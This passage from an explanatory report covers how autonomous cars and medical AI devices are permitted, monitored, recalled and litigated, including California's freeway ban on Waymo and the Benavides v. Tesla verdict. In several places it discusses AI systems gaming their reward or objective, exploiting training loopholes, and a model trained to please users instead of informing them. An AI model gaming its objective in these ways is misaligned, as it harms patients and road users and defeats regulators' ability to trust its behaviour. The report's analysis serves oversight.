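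The order covers only crashes, which is a serious gap for anyone looking for a faulty objective, because a car can follow a dangerous priority hundreds of times without crashing. For example, the order did not require Waymo to report the times its cars passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone.

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory incident reporting essential to the agency's work. The argument is strong, because even a company with an excellent average record may have a pattern of dangerous behaviour that it has not noticed or does not want to publish. If the reporting order also covered traffic violations, as Britain's rules for pilot schemes do, companies would have more work, but the reports would reveal some of these patterns before anyone was hurt.

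### California

States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads, and California has some of the most detailed rules. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to run a robotaxi service.

Regulations that the California DMV adopted in April 2026 require companies to drive 50,000 test miles in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and to submit a structured safety case, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. Meeting the mileage requirement proves little by itself. If a car completes 50,000 miles without a crash, the company can say with 95% confidence only that it crashes less than once per 16,700 miles. That is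 barely better than the low estimate for human drivers in San Francisco, one police-reported crash per 15,400 miles. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case.

The new rules also end disengagement reports, in which a company could improve its numbers without making its cars safer. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that stakeholders wanted a different measure to avoid burdensome reports of routine events unrelated to safety. Companies now report system failures that affect the car's ability to drive. SAE, which coined the technical term for these failures, defines them as malfunctions. If companies read California's rule the same way, they may not report dangerous behavior that follows from the car's objective, since nothing in the car has malfunctioned.

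The regulations provide two other sources of information that could fill this gap. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that since 1 July 2026 police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see an apparent traffic violation. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. These notices give the DMV a count that the manufacturer does not control, although officers see only a small share of violations.

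Companies must also report how many miles they drive, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Officials can then calculate rates, such as notices per mile. Ten notices would be alarming for a fleet that drove 20,000 miles but much less so for one that drove 20 million.

The DMV can limit how many cars a fleet has and where, how fast and in what weather they drive, without suspending the whole permit. In November 2026 it restricted Waymo in this way after the company's cars had repeatedly driven into freeway construction zones.

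| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Waymo pauses freeway rides to improve how its cars handle construction |
| June | Waymo recalls about 3,900 cars over the same problem, and later resumes freeway rides |
| 5 November | Three Waymo cars enter a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A Waymo car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280; Waymo changes where its cars may drive, to reduce their exposure to closures |
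| 9 November | Three more cars drive through coned-off roadworks |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo from California freeways |
| Late November | Waymo announces a recall of about 4,500 cars |

The two sets of three cars were among 11 that had entered closed lanes since 1 October, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries when its cars entered construction zones in November. The DMV still called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they were driving where people were working. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

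The DMV acted six days after the Burlingame incident, about two weeks before the news of the recall. Its order covered only California, but Waymo then also suspended freeway rides in other states. Waymo's cars could still drive on ordinary streets, where their record is much better documented. A regulator who could only allow or ban the whole service might have hesitated, because a complete ban would also have removed the benefit of those rides.

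Waymo had a deployment permit throughout, but this did not prevent its cars from entering construction zones again after the June recall. The DMV has access to the company's evidence, but the public account does not show whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or gave them too little priority. The DMV should find out which before it lifts the ban, because better cone detection will not help if the planning software can still route a car past the cones.

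### China

In China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology approves vehicle models, and cities decide which roads companies may use for tests and robotaxi services. In November 2023 the ministry and three other departments set up a pilot programme for level 3 and level 4 vehicles. Applicants must pass tests and safety assessments, and officials can suspend a pilot. In December 2025 the ministry approved the first two level 3 models, which may drive themselves only on certain roads and at limited speeds.

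Mandatory national standards on cybersecurity, software updates and data recording began to apply in January 2026. The data recording standard matters most for judging the car's objective, because investigators need to know what the car sensed and did before a crash. However, the recorder doesn't have to show why the planner chose one action over another. The ministry has also been preparing a mandatory safety standard for the driving system itself.

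China, the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan helped lead the work on the UN text for countries outside the shared approval system, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). If China's national standard follows that text, a company may be able to use much of the same safety case in China and Europe, though it would still need separate approvals.

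### How the rules compare

| | Who gives permission? | Standard | Main evidence | Does anyone examine the objective? | What must companies report? | How can permission end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Transport secretary | Careful and competent human drivers | Safety case, safety management and tests (pilots) | Not routinely, but the Act lets investigators demand documents | Collisions and traffic infractions (pilots) | Suspension or withdrawal, even after one infraction, once the Act is in force |
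| UN Regulation 185 | National approval authorities | Competent and careful human driver | Safety case, safety management and tests | Only as far as the safety case covers it | Safety in service | National authority withdraws approval |
| EU regulation of 2022 | National approval authorities | No unreasonable risk, with an indicative death rate | Audit and tests | Partly; German law bans weighing people by personal characteristics | Safety in service | National authority withdraws approval |
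| US federal law | Nobody; the maker certifies | Equipment standards and no unreasonable risk | The maker's own tests | Only in an investigation | Certain crashes | Recall |
| California | DMV, plus the utilities commission for robotaxis | Safe to operate on public roads | Test miles and safety case | Only as far as the safety case covers it | Collisions, system failures and mileage | Restriction, suspension or loss of permit |
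| China | Industry ministry for models, cities for roads | National and local requirements | Tests and safety assessments | Not expressly | Accidents and operating data | Suspension or removal from the pilot |

### Acting late or approving on paper

Companies generally prefer rules that judge results, because they can then choose their own design and release it without waiting. Delaying a safe car also exposes the public to more crashes. For example, the hypothetical fleet of 3,000 robotaxis drives 300,000 miles a day and has 2.78 fewer crashes per million miles than human drivers. Delaying it by 180 days would result in about 150 more crashes, most of them minor.

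A review could still be worth the delay. If it caught a flaw that would have caused three crashes a day for 50 days, it would prevent 150 crashes, as many as the delay would add. The delay does less harm if the review takes place while the fleet is small. With 50 cars instead of 3,000, the same delay would lead to only two or three extra crashes, unless it also postponed the fleet's later growth.

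Judging driverless vehicles by their results works badly for rare and irreversible harm, because somebody has to be hurt before the figures show a problem. It also depends on good reports. A federal regulator can move quickly when it chooses to. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, but the cars were already on the road by then.

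Requiring approval in advance can stop a dangerous car before its first trip if the examiner finds the danger. Volkswagen's diesel cars received European type approval even though their software cheated on the emissions test. A safety case is harder to fake with a single trick, but a company can still provide sound evidence about the sensors and say little about what the planner does when two priorities conflict.

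Software updates make a one-time approval less reliable. An examiner who approved Waymo's software before the update that led to the school-bus violations would have seen the car stay stopped for school buses. But if every small update needed a full new approval, a company might take months to deliver an urgent repair. A regulator could reasonably let companies release repairs quickly if they first rerun a fixed set of conflict tests, including one with a stopped school bus and another vehicle waiting behind the car.

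Most of these systems now combine the two approaches to some degree. Britain will authorise a vehicle and then publish a yearly assessment of how the whole fleet performs. California has permits as well as police notices and restrictions. The US federal government still relies mostly on results, although the bill in Congress would have added a safety case.

California's freeway ban suggests that being able to restrict a permit quickly is at least as valuable as a demanding examination before granting it. Officials could act on a pattern of dangerous behaviour without waiting for an injury or proving what had caused it. To do so, they needed reports of incidents without crashes and a permit they could change road by road.

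A regulator could ask a company for a list of everything that can take priority over stopping for a person, a signal or a closed road, and for the results of tests in which those priorities conflict. This would not require the regulator to approve the company's reward function line by line, which few agencies have the staff to do. Companies may object that the list would reveal trade secrets. The regulator can keep it confidential, as the British Act requires for much of the information officials obtain, and still use it to refuse permission.

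## Getting and keeping permission for autonomous surgery and treatment

US federal law lets carmakers certify their own vehicles, but most medical devices that could seriously injure a patient need FDA review before hospitals can buy them. The FDA's review system is older than learned software. Reviewers check whether a device is safe and works for its stated use, but they seldom ask directly what objective the designers gave it.

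### Three classes of device

The FDA sorts devices by risk. Class I devices, such as bandages, need only meet general rules, such as those on manufacturing quality and labelling. Class II devices must also meet special controls, requirements written for one type of device. Class III devices, such as implanted defibrillators, carry the highest risks. Makers usually bring a device to market by one of three paths.

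| Path | Used for | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II | The device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, meaning a similar device already legally on sale |
| De Novo | A new type of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate | General and special controls are enough to make it safe and effective |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | Class III | The device's own evidence, usually including clinical studies, shows that it is safe and effective |

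A device that gets through De Novo can serve as the predicate for later ones. Agler also lists an exemption for devices that treat fewer than 8,000 US patients a year, whose makers need to show only that the probable benefit outweighs the risk.

Most AI devices have taken the 510(k) path, which is quick because the maker can rely on what the FDA already knows about the predicate. But small differences can add up. Suppose each new device makes 5% more errors than its predicate, a difference too small for most tests to detect. After 15 generations the error rate will have doubled, even though each device looked equivalent to the one before.

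Autonomy can make a device ineligible for this path. A new device may differ technically from its predicate only if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question. A robot that chooses its own cuts may have the same arms as one that follows the surgeon's hands, but it adds the risk that the robot will select the wrong duct to cut. Agler warns makers that adding autonomy to a class II device may mean it needs a PMA, and advises them to talk to the FDA early.

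Some software that only gives advice is not legally a medical device. To be exempt, it must not process medical images or physiological signals, must display or analyse medical information, must give its recommendations to a health professional, and must let the professional independently review the basis for them. A program like the AI Clinician would probably not qualify, because sepsis is urgent and a doctor can't easily check why a learned policy recommends one of 25 dose combinations over the others.

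### Autonomy the FDA already allows

Implanted defibrillators have corrected dangerous heart rhythms without human help since the 1980s. They have to act within seconds, which leaves no time for human supervision, so the FDA instead requires strong evidence before approving them.

A device's class can also fall as experience grows, as happened with automatic insulin delivery. In 2016 the FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which adjusts background insulin from glucose readings, through the PMA path. The main trial followed 123 people for three months, or about 31 patient-years, and recorded no severe low blood sugar. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used for cars, this shows with 95% confidence only that such events happen less than about once per ten patient-years. In 2019 the FDA authorised a rival controller, Tandem's Control-IQ, through De Novo. That decision placed this type of controller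 in class II with special controls, so later ones could use the 510(k) path.

Surgical robots have gained autonomy in smaller steps. Moon Surgical's Maestro system, which has a 510(k) clearance, uses machine learning to track the surgeon's instruments and moves the camera to keep a chosen one centred in the picture. A centred instrument is a proxy for a useful view, so if a vessel starts bleeding at the edge of the picture, the camera may follow the instrument away from it. But the surgeon is watching the screen and can take over the camera, and the camera doesn't cut tissue.

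The gallbladder robot from Johns Hopkins would raise much harder questions, because it clips and cuts by itself.

### Guidance that leaves out autonomous robots

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of surgical robots should submit for review. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the 50-page document covers topics including delays in the system's response, control of instrument position, cybersecurity, clinical data and training.

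The FDA's draft guidance on surgical robots covers those that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises. It excludes autonomous robots and those whose operator is outside the operating room, though the FDA says some of its advice may be relevant to them, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). Medmarc, an insurer, says the draft appears to be the first formal guidance on surgical robots from the FDA's device centre, more than 30 years after the first robotic operation in the United States.

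Makers of autonomous robots can still apply, but they have to work out with FDA staff what evidence to submit. This is awkward because another federal agency, the health research funder ARPA-H, is funding such machines. It has announced grants of up to $175.3 million over five years, partly for autonomous robots that would treat strokes from inside blood vessels.

Industry and patient groups mostly asked for changes within the scope of the FDA's draft guidance on robotic surgery devices. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that they want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation. The questions about simulation also matter for robots trained with machine learning, because a simulator may not measure harms such as bleeding.

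The FDA scheduled a separate public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on medical robots with autonomous or remote capabilities. In *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the agency invited makers, clinicians and patients to describe their experience with such robots and help it weigh benefits against risks. The agenda included basic terminology and future policy, so the agency was still at an early stage.

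The FDA will probably finish the existing draft guidance well before any rules for autonomous robots. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finishing that draft and separate guidance on AI-enabled devices, and drafting advice on generative AI.

### Devices and medical practice

The FDA regulates devices, and the states license the people who practise medicine. Federal law also lets doctors use a legally sold device for purposes the FDA never reviewed. A driverless-car permit can restrict a car to certain streets, but a label that limits a robot to gallbladder surgery does not by itself stop a surgeon from using it for other operations. Hospitals can impose their own limits, and a maker can program the robot not to perform those operations.

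The division works less well when the device makes the decisions a doctor would normally make. In October 2026, Utah announced three pilots in which AI plans pelvic-floor exercises, prescribes for acne or renews prescriptions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that state officials agreed not to enforce certain laws on professional practice against the companies.

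The prescription-renewal pilot has sensible hard limits. August AI's system may renew only existing, non-controlled medicines for stable adults, and may not change a dose or start a new drug. At first, a licensed prescriber checks each renewal before the patient gets it. In later phases the check comes afterwards, so a patient with a wrong 90-day renewal could take the medicine for weeks before anyone corrected it.

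The Cicero Institute, a US policy group, has proposed a model law that goes much further. States would license companies to provide care through AI, including AI that diagnoses and prescribes without supervision of each case. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a new system would get a provisional licence for two years, then a full one if it performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state did not decide within 90 days, the system would get the provisional licence automatically, based on the company's sworn statement. Bills based on earlier versions of the model law failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.

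The standard resembles Britain's "careful and competent" driver standard and is just as hard to measure. The automatic licence is the greater concern, because a state with too few examiners would approve systems that nobody had examined. Delay also harms patients with no doctor nearby, as supporters could point out, but a state can shorten the wait by hiring examiners.

Hospitals that build their own AI don't fit neatly into either system. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has called on Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

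### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, as chatbots do. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a request for early comments rather than policy, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

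#### Two axes of risk

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) would place each function of a device on two axes. The first is the function's activity, which has four steps: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A program that scores future heart risk is low on the activity axis, while one that prescribes medication by itself is at the top.

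These axes roughly match two terms in the formula for expected injuries: the chance that nobody steps in (u) and the chance that an unstopped error injures someone (h). They leave out how often the flaw appears (p) and how many times people use the device (n). A symptom checker with 10 million uses and one injury per 100,000 uses would injure 100 people. A surgical robot would rank higher on both axes, but with 1,000 operations and one injury per 100 operations, it would injure ten.

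A function can also move along the activity axis during use. For example, a chatbot may begin with general facts about chest pain and end by telling the patient to skip the hospital. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA would look at how specific and personal an output is. Avoiding the word "recommend" or adding "talk to your doctor" might not make an output less directive.

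Makers would have a reason to try such tricks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that if a small change in a device's description leads to much stricter requirements, makers may design around the boundary instead of the risk. This resembles specification gaming, except that a company does it instead of a machine. The Chamber, a business lobby, wants requirements to rise gradually and opposes using the axes to set a device's legal class. A gradual scale would reduce the incentive, but someone would still have to place each device on it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not explain how the axes relate to classes I to III.

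The FDA also asks about tools that tell patients when to seek urgent care. These tools can miss emergencies or send patients to hospital unnecessarily, so their objective needs to penalise both errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have an emergency. A tool penalised only for missed emergencies could get a perfect score by sending all 1,000 to hospital, 990 of them unnecessarily.

#### An exam for machines

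The FDA is considering a pre-sale assessment loosely modelled on how clinicians qualify. It quotes studies that favour something like medical training, with examinations, supervised practice and periodic reassessment. In *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, Eglovitch (2026) reports that the agency would assess the finished product as patients or doctors would use it, because the range of possible inputs may be too large for ordinary software testing.

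The assessment would have two parts. Benchmarking would test the device's knowledge, analysis, communication and safety behaviour on prepared cases. Clinical confirmation would then check its performance under real or realistic conditions, with methods ranging from tests on old patient records to a full clinical study. One option is shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal care but staff do not act on its output.

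Makers would choose the scope of the tests, the scoring rules, the expert judges and the pass mark in advance. This stops them from changing the pass mark after seeing the results, but it also lets them design much of the test they have to pass. The FDA asks whether qualified independent organisations could run parts of the assessment or maintain the test data, which would help if those organisations also kept some cases secret.

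Shadow deployment shows what the program would have recommended, but not what would have happened to the patient if doctors had followed the recommendation. If a sepsis program recommends less fluid than the doctor gave and the patient recovers, nobody knows whether less fluid would have been better or fatal. Shadow deployment also can't measure automation bias, since staff don't act on the output.

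The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks. This seems right for safety as well as for business, because a program that matches a person's score on a medical exam may lack many abilities that the person has and the exam doesn't check.

Lenz argues that acceptance criteria should come from the design inputs, the requirements engineers set before building, and that the paper does not discuss how to write these for a generative device. This criticism matters most for a reviewer of objectives. If a maker requires reassuring answers and tests whether the answers are reassuring, a high score means the device has met a bad requirement.

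#### Agents and borrowed models

The FDA asks separately about agents, which plan and carry out several steps or use other software. An agent that only writes clinical notes might not be a medical device, but one that controls another medical device could be. Errors accumulate across these steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time. Testing single steps would therefore overstate the agent's reliability on the whole task.

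Many of these products will run on a model from another company, which may change it without the device maker's knowledge. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, and device makers could then refer to it. Hall Render's list of what these filings might contain includes the origin of the training data, known failures and safety guardrails. The list omits the reward used in training, which might lead a model to please users instead of informing them.

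#### Approving more and checking later

The paper discusses whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeated benchmarking or having clinicians review a sample of outputs. This appeals because real use may reveal faults no test would find. Lenz notes that the FDA's device centre has offered a similar trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

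Reviewing a sample of outputs is a weak protection against rare harm. If a flaw appears in one output in 10,000 and clinicians review 1% of outputs, about 100 cases will have occurred by the time they can expect to see one. Monitoring would work better if the device flagged the riskiest outputs for review, though someone would have to check that it flagged the right ones.

More than 500 comments had arrived, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Congress may also act. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) describes a draft bill that would divide oversight of health AI between the FDA and the federal health IT office and let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis.

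### The European Union

EU law comes closer to addressing what a medical AI system is for. The Medical Device Regulation, in force for new devices since 2021, and the AI Act of 2024 apply together.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Under rule 22, a treatment device is in class III if its built-in diagnosis largely determines how it manages the patient, as in a closed-loop system. An automatic insulin system can therefore be in the EU's highest class while its US counterpart is in class II. Under rule 11, software that informs treatment decisions is in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

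For devices above class I, a notified body checks the maker's evidence. Notified bodies are mostly private organisations that national authorities appoint and makers pay. If a device needs this check and contains AI that affects safety, the AI Act treats it as high-risk, and the notified body is meant to check compliance with both laws in one procedure.

Several parts of the AI Act bear on the objective:

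- Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health and safety, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds it defined in advance.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it.
- Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors and to feedback loops in systems that keep learning.
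- Annex IV requires technical documents that state "what the system is designed to optimise for".

Under the last requirement, which is unusual, a sepsis program's provider would have to write down that the program maximises 90-day survival. Article 9 should then lead the provider to consider permanent kidney damage, which that objective leaves out, and article 15 to consider what the program does when a lab result is six hours old. But the articles do not specify how much kidney damage is acceptable for one more survivor. A provider could also describe the objective accurately but analyse it badly, and a notified body with little experience of learned systems might accept the analysis.

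Makers of medical devices do not have to comply with these articles until 2 August 2028. The original deadline was 2 August 2027, but amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 delayed it by a year. A device already on sale by the 2028 deadline is exempt until its maker changes the design significantly, so an old objective could remain in use for years.

Vehicles are largely outside the Act because the EU already had a separate system for approving them. The Act lists them in a group of products to which these articles do not apply directly, but the Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices into the same group. This would reduce the duplicate paperwork that device makers complain of under the two laws. But a sepsis program's provider might no longer have to document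 the program's objective unless new device rules required it.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) still relies mainly on device regulations from 2002, and accepts many devices with EU certification. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Under the 2002 regulations, makers of some medical software can certify it themselves, and the MHRA plans to put more medical software in higher risk classes. In its AI Airlock programme, the agency works with makers to find where existing rules fit AI badly before it writes new ones.

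### Changing a device after approval

Makers expect to retrain the AI in their devices after review, whereas a conventional device changes little. The FDA therefore lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result counts as a pass and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Covington traces the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for changes that the provider described in advance.

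These plans suit narrow changes, such as retraining a detector on images from a new scanner. Hall Render points out that they suit generative AI less well, because makers can't easily predict changes to prompts or to another company's model.

A reviewer should check whether a plan would let the maker change the objective. Lowering the penalty for overdoses may take one line of code, but it changes how much harm the device is trained to tolerate, so it should require a new application. Even retraining under the same objective needs care, because a more capable version may exploit a flaw that the old one did not, as happened in Pan and colleagues' tests.

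### Reports and recalls

US device makers must generally report a death or serious injury within 30 days of learning that their device may have caused it. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have their own reporting duties, but individual doctors report voluntarily. In the EU and Britain, makers must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the gravest ones sooner.

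The legal definition of a malfunction includes a failure to meet specifications or to "otherwise perform as intended", which could cover a device that gamed its objective. But a device that followed a bad rule did what its maker intended, so a near miss might never appear in the reports.

Many injuries from a bad objective would also look like effects of the illness. In the intensive-care records that Gottesman and colleagues used, 21% of sepsis patients died. If a faulty program raised that to 22%, about 220 patients in a group of 1,000 would die instead of 210. That difference is well within normal variation, and no single doctor would have reason to file a report. The hospital could find the problem only by comparing large groups of similar patients treated with and without the program.

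Reports may also describe an injury that happened while a device was in use but had nothing to do with it. The maker of the TruDi sinus-surgery system says this about the reports on its device.

Recalls provide somewhat firmer evidence, because the maker or the FDA has concluded that something needs correcting. In August 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale universities reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that 60 FDA-authorised AI devices accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of these came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for devices authorised under similar rules.

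The FDA had authorised about 1,000 AI devices by then, so around 6% had been recalled, an average of three times each. The early recalls suggest that reviews before sale missed problems that soon appeared in ordinary use, though closer attention to new products may also partly explain them. A recall can be as minor as a software correction, and the total does not measure how many patients were hurt.

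The figures also don't show how many of the recalls involved a flawed objective. The FDA often records the cause of a recall as "software design", which could mean a coding error or a dosing formula that gave too little weight to low blood sugar. An investigator would need the manufacturer's records to tell which it was.

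## Deciding who is liable when someone is hurt

An injured person who wants compensation usually has to show that somebody was careless or sold something defective. This is difficult when the flaw is in a machine's objective, because the machine did what the objective rewarded, nobody intended the injury, and the flaw may lie in a few numbers that only the maker has seen. California could bar Waymo from freeways without establishing why its cars had entered construction zones, but a court generally has to decide what caused an injury before it orders anyone to pay.

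### One car and three kinds of claim

Three legal ideas cover most claims:

- Negligence makes people pay for harm that they cause by failing to take reasonable care.
- A design defect makes a product unreasonably dangerous even if the factory built it exactly as planned.
- Strict liability makes someone pay without proof of carelessness, though a person who sues a product's maker usually still has to prove a defect.

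Suppose a company trains a car with a reward of 1 point per km and a penalty of 20,000 points for a collision. By Knox and colleagues' method, one collision every 20,000 km is acceptable under this reward, a worse rate than even the low estimate for human drivers in San Francisco. To save a few seconds, the car pulls out in front of a cyclist and breaks her leg.

To prove negligence, the cyclist could argue that a careful company would have done this calculation, which takes minutes. Her case is weaker if the company tested the car thoroughly and met every official standard. Burton and colleagues explain that in English law, meeting such standards is generally evidence of reasonable care, and that a maker is not negligent if it had no reason to expect a safe product to become dangerous later. If the car had gamed its reward, the engineers could say that nobody foresaw the loophole. That argument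 gets weaker as researchers publish more examples of such gaming, because a maker can foresee that a learning system may find some loophole without knowing which one.

In a design defect claim, the cyclist doesn't have to prove that the engineers were careless. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out Florida's two tests. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or foreseeable use. Few people would expect a car to risk injuring a cyclist to save a few seconds. Under the second, a product is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

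### Is a safer objective a reasonable alternative design?

Raising the collision penalty is an alternative design that costs nothing to program, but it can make trips slower, and that delay has a cost. Suppose that with a penalty of 829,000 points, the car takes 30 seconds longer per trip and injures four fewer people per million trips. At $18 an hour, the delay costs $150,000 per million trips. If the average injury costs $250,000, the higher penalty saves $1 million in injury costs, and a jury could easily call it reasonable. If each trip took five minutes longer instead, the delay would cost $1.5 million, more than the injuries prevented, and the company would have a defence.

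The cyclist also has to show that the safer objective would have prevented her injury. Her experts could retrain the car with the higher penalty and run both versions through a reconstruction of the crash. If the original hit her in 90 of 100 runs and the retrained car in 10, that would be strong evidence. They should retrain several copies, because results can vary with the random starting point. They should also check that the new version doesn't cause other crashes, for instance by braking for hazards that aren't there.

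The company might reply that a car with such a large penalty would never have learned to drive. Florida courts assess a design by what was known when the product was made, so the cyclist would need evidence that a solution existed then. In 2021, Knox and colleagues suggested raising the penalty in stages, but they did not test the idea.

A safer objective can therefore meet the legal test in principle. But to show this, the cyclist needs the company's reward function, its training software and a lot of computing power, which may cost more than she could win for a broken leg.

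### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A dispute over alternative designs began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. A driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, dropped his phone and reached down for it. His car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, killing her, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. The driver was pressing the accelerator, and the two sides disputed whether this had switched off the emergency braking. Tesla argued that the braking system was designed only to prevent collisions with a vehicle ahead in the same lane. If so, the car met its specification, and the question was whether the specification was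 good enough. The claimants did not need to show that the car had gamed its specification.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the three alternatives the claimants proposed: restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, watching the driver with a camera, and braking for hazards outside the lane. The claimants pointed out that Cadillac already restricted its system to certain roads. They also had evidence that Tesla's checks on driver attention were weak. In three months the car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, after which the driver often parked for a moment and then resumed driving with Autopilot.

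In August 2025 a jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside.

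Tesla's appeal was still pending in November 2026, when the company again blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The claimants reply that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Three state attorneys general want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The Chamber would base that limit on Tesla's share of the compensation, which gives about $128 million. The trial judge based it on the full $129 million in compensation, which gives $387 million and leaves the punitive award intact.

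The verdict may matter most to people outside the car. Marquette University Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have received no damages. A driverless car has no driver to bear that share of the fault, so its maker or operator would probably bear more of the responsibility.

Criminal law is worse at dividing responsibility. After Uber's test car killed a woman in Tempe, a prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging the company. A grand jury later indicted the car's operator for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors could point to the television show on the operator's phone, whereas Uber's mistakes were spread over several decisions by different people. This difference helps explain how an operator becomes a "moral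 crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they only partly controlled.

### The EU's new rules on evidence

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), addresses the cyclist's problem of getting evidence. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, including AI systems that run over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Foreseeable use includes some lapses of concentration by the user, and warnings alone can't make a defective product safe.

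The directive comes close to addressing gaming in its preamble, which says that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The maker also remains liable for defects that arise later from updates or machine learning under its control. It has a defence if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. A reward function that penalises collisions too little would not qualify, because anyone with access to the function can find the error by arithmetic. A loophole that appeared in only one of many training runs might qualify. However, a country can remove this defence for some types of product.

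To obtain evidence from the company, the cyclist first has to show that her claim is plausible, using material such as a police report and records of similar crashes. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. She could ask for the reward function and the planner's scores from just before the crash. The company may have to compile existing data into a new document, but it can't disclose scores that the car never saved.

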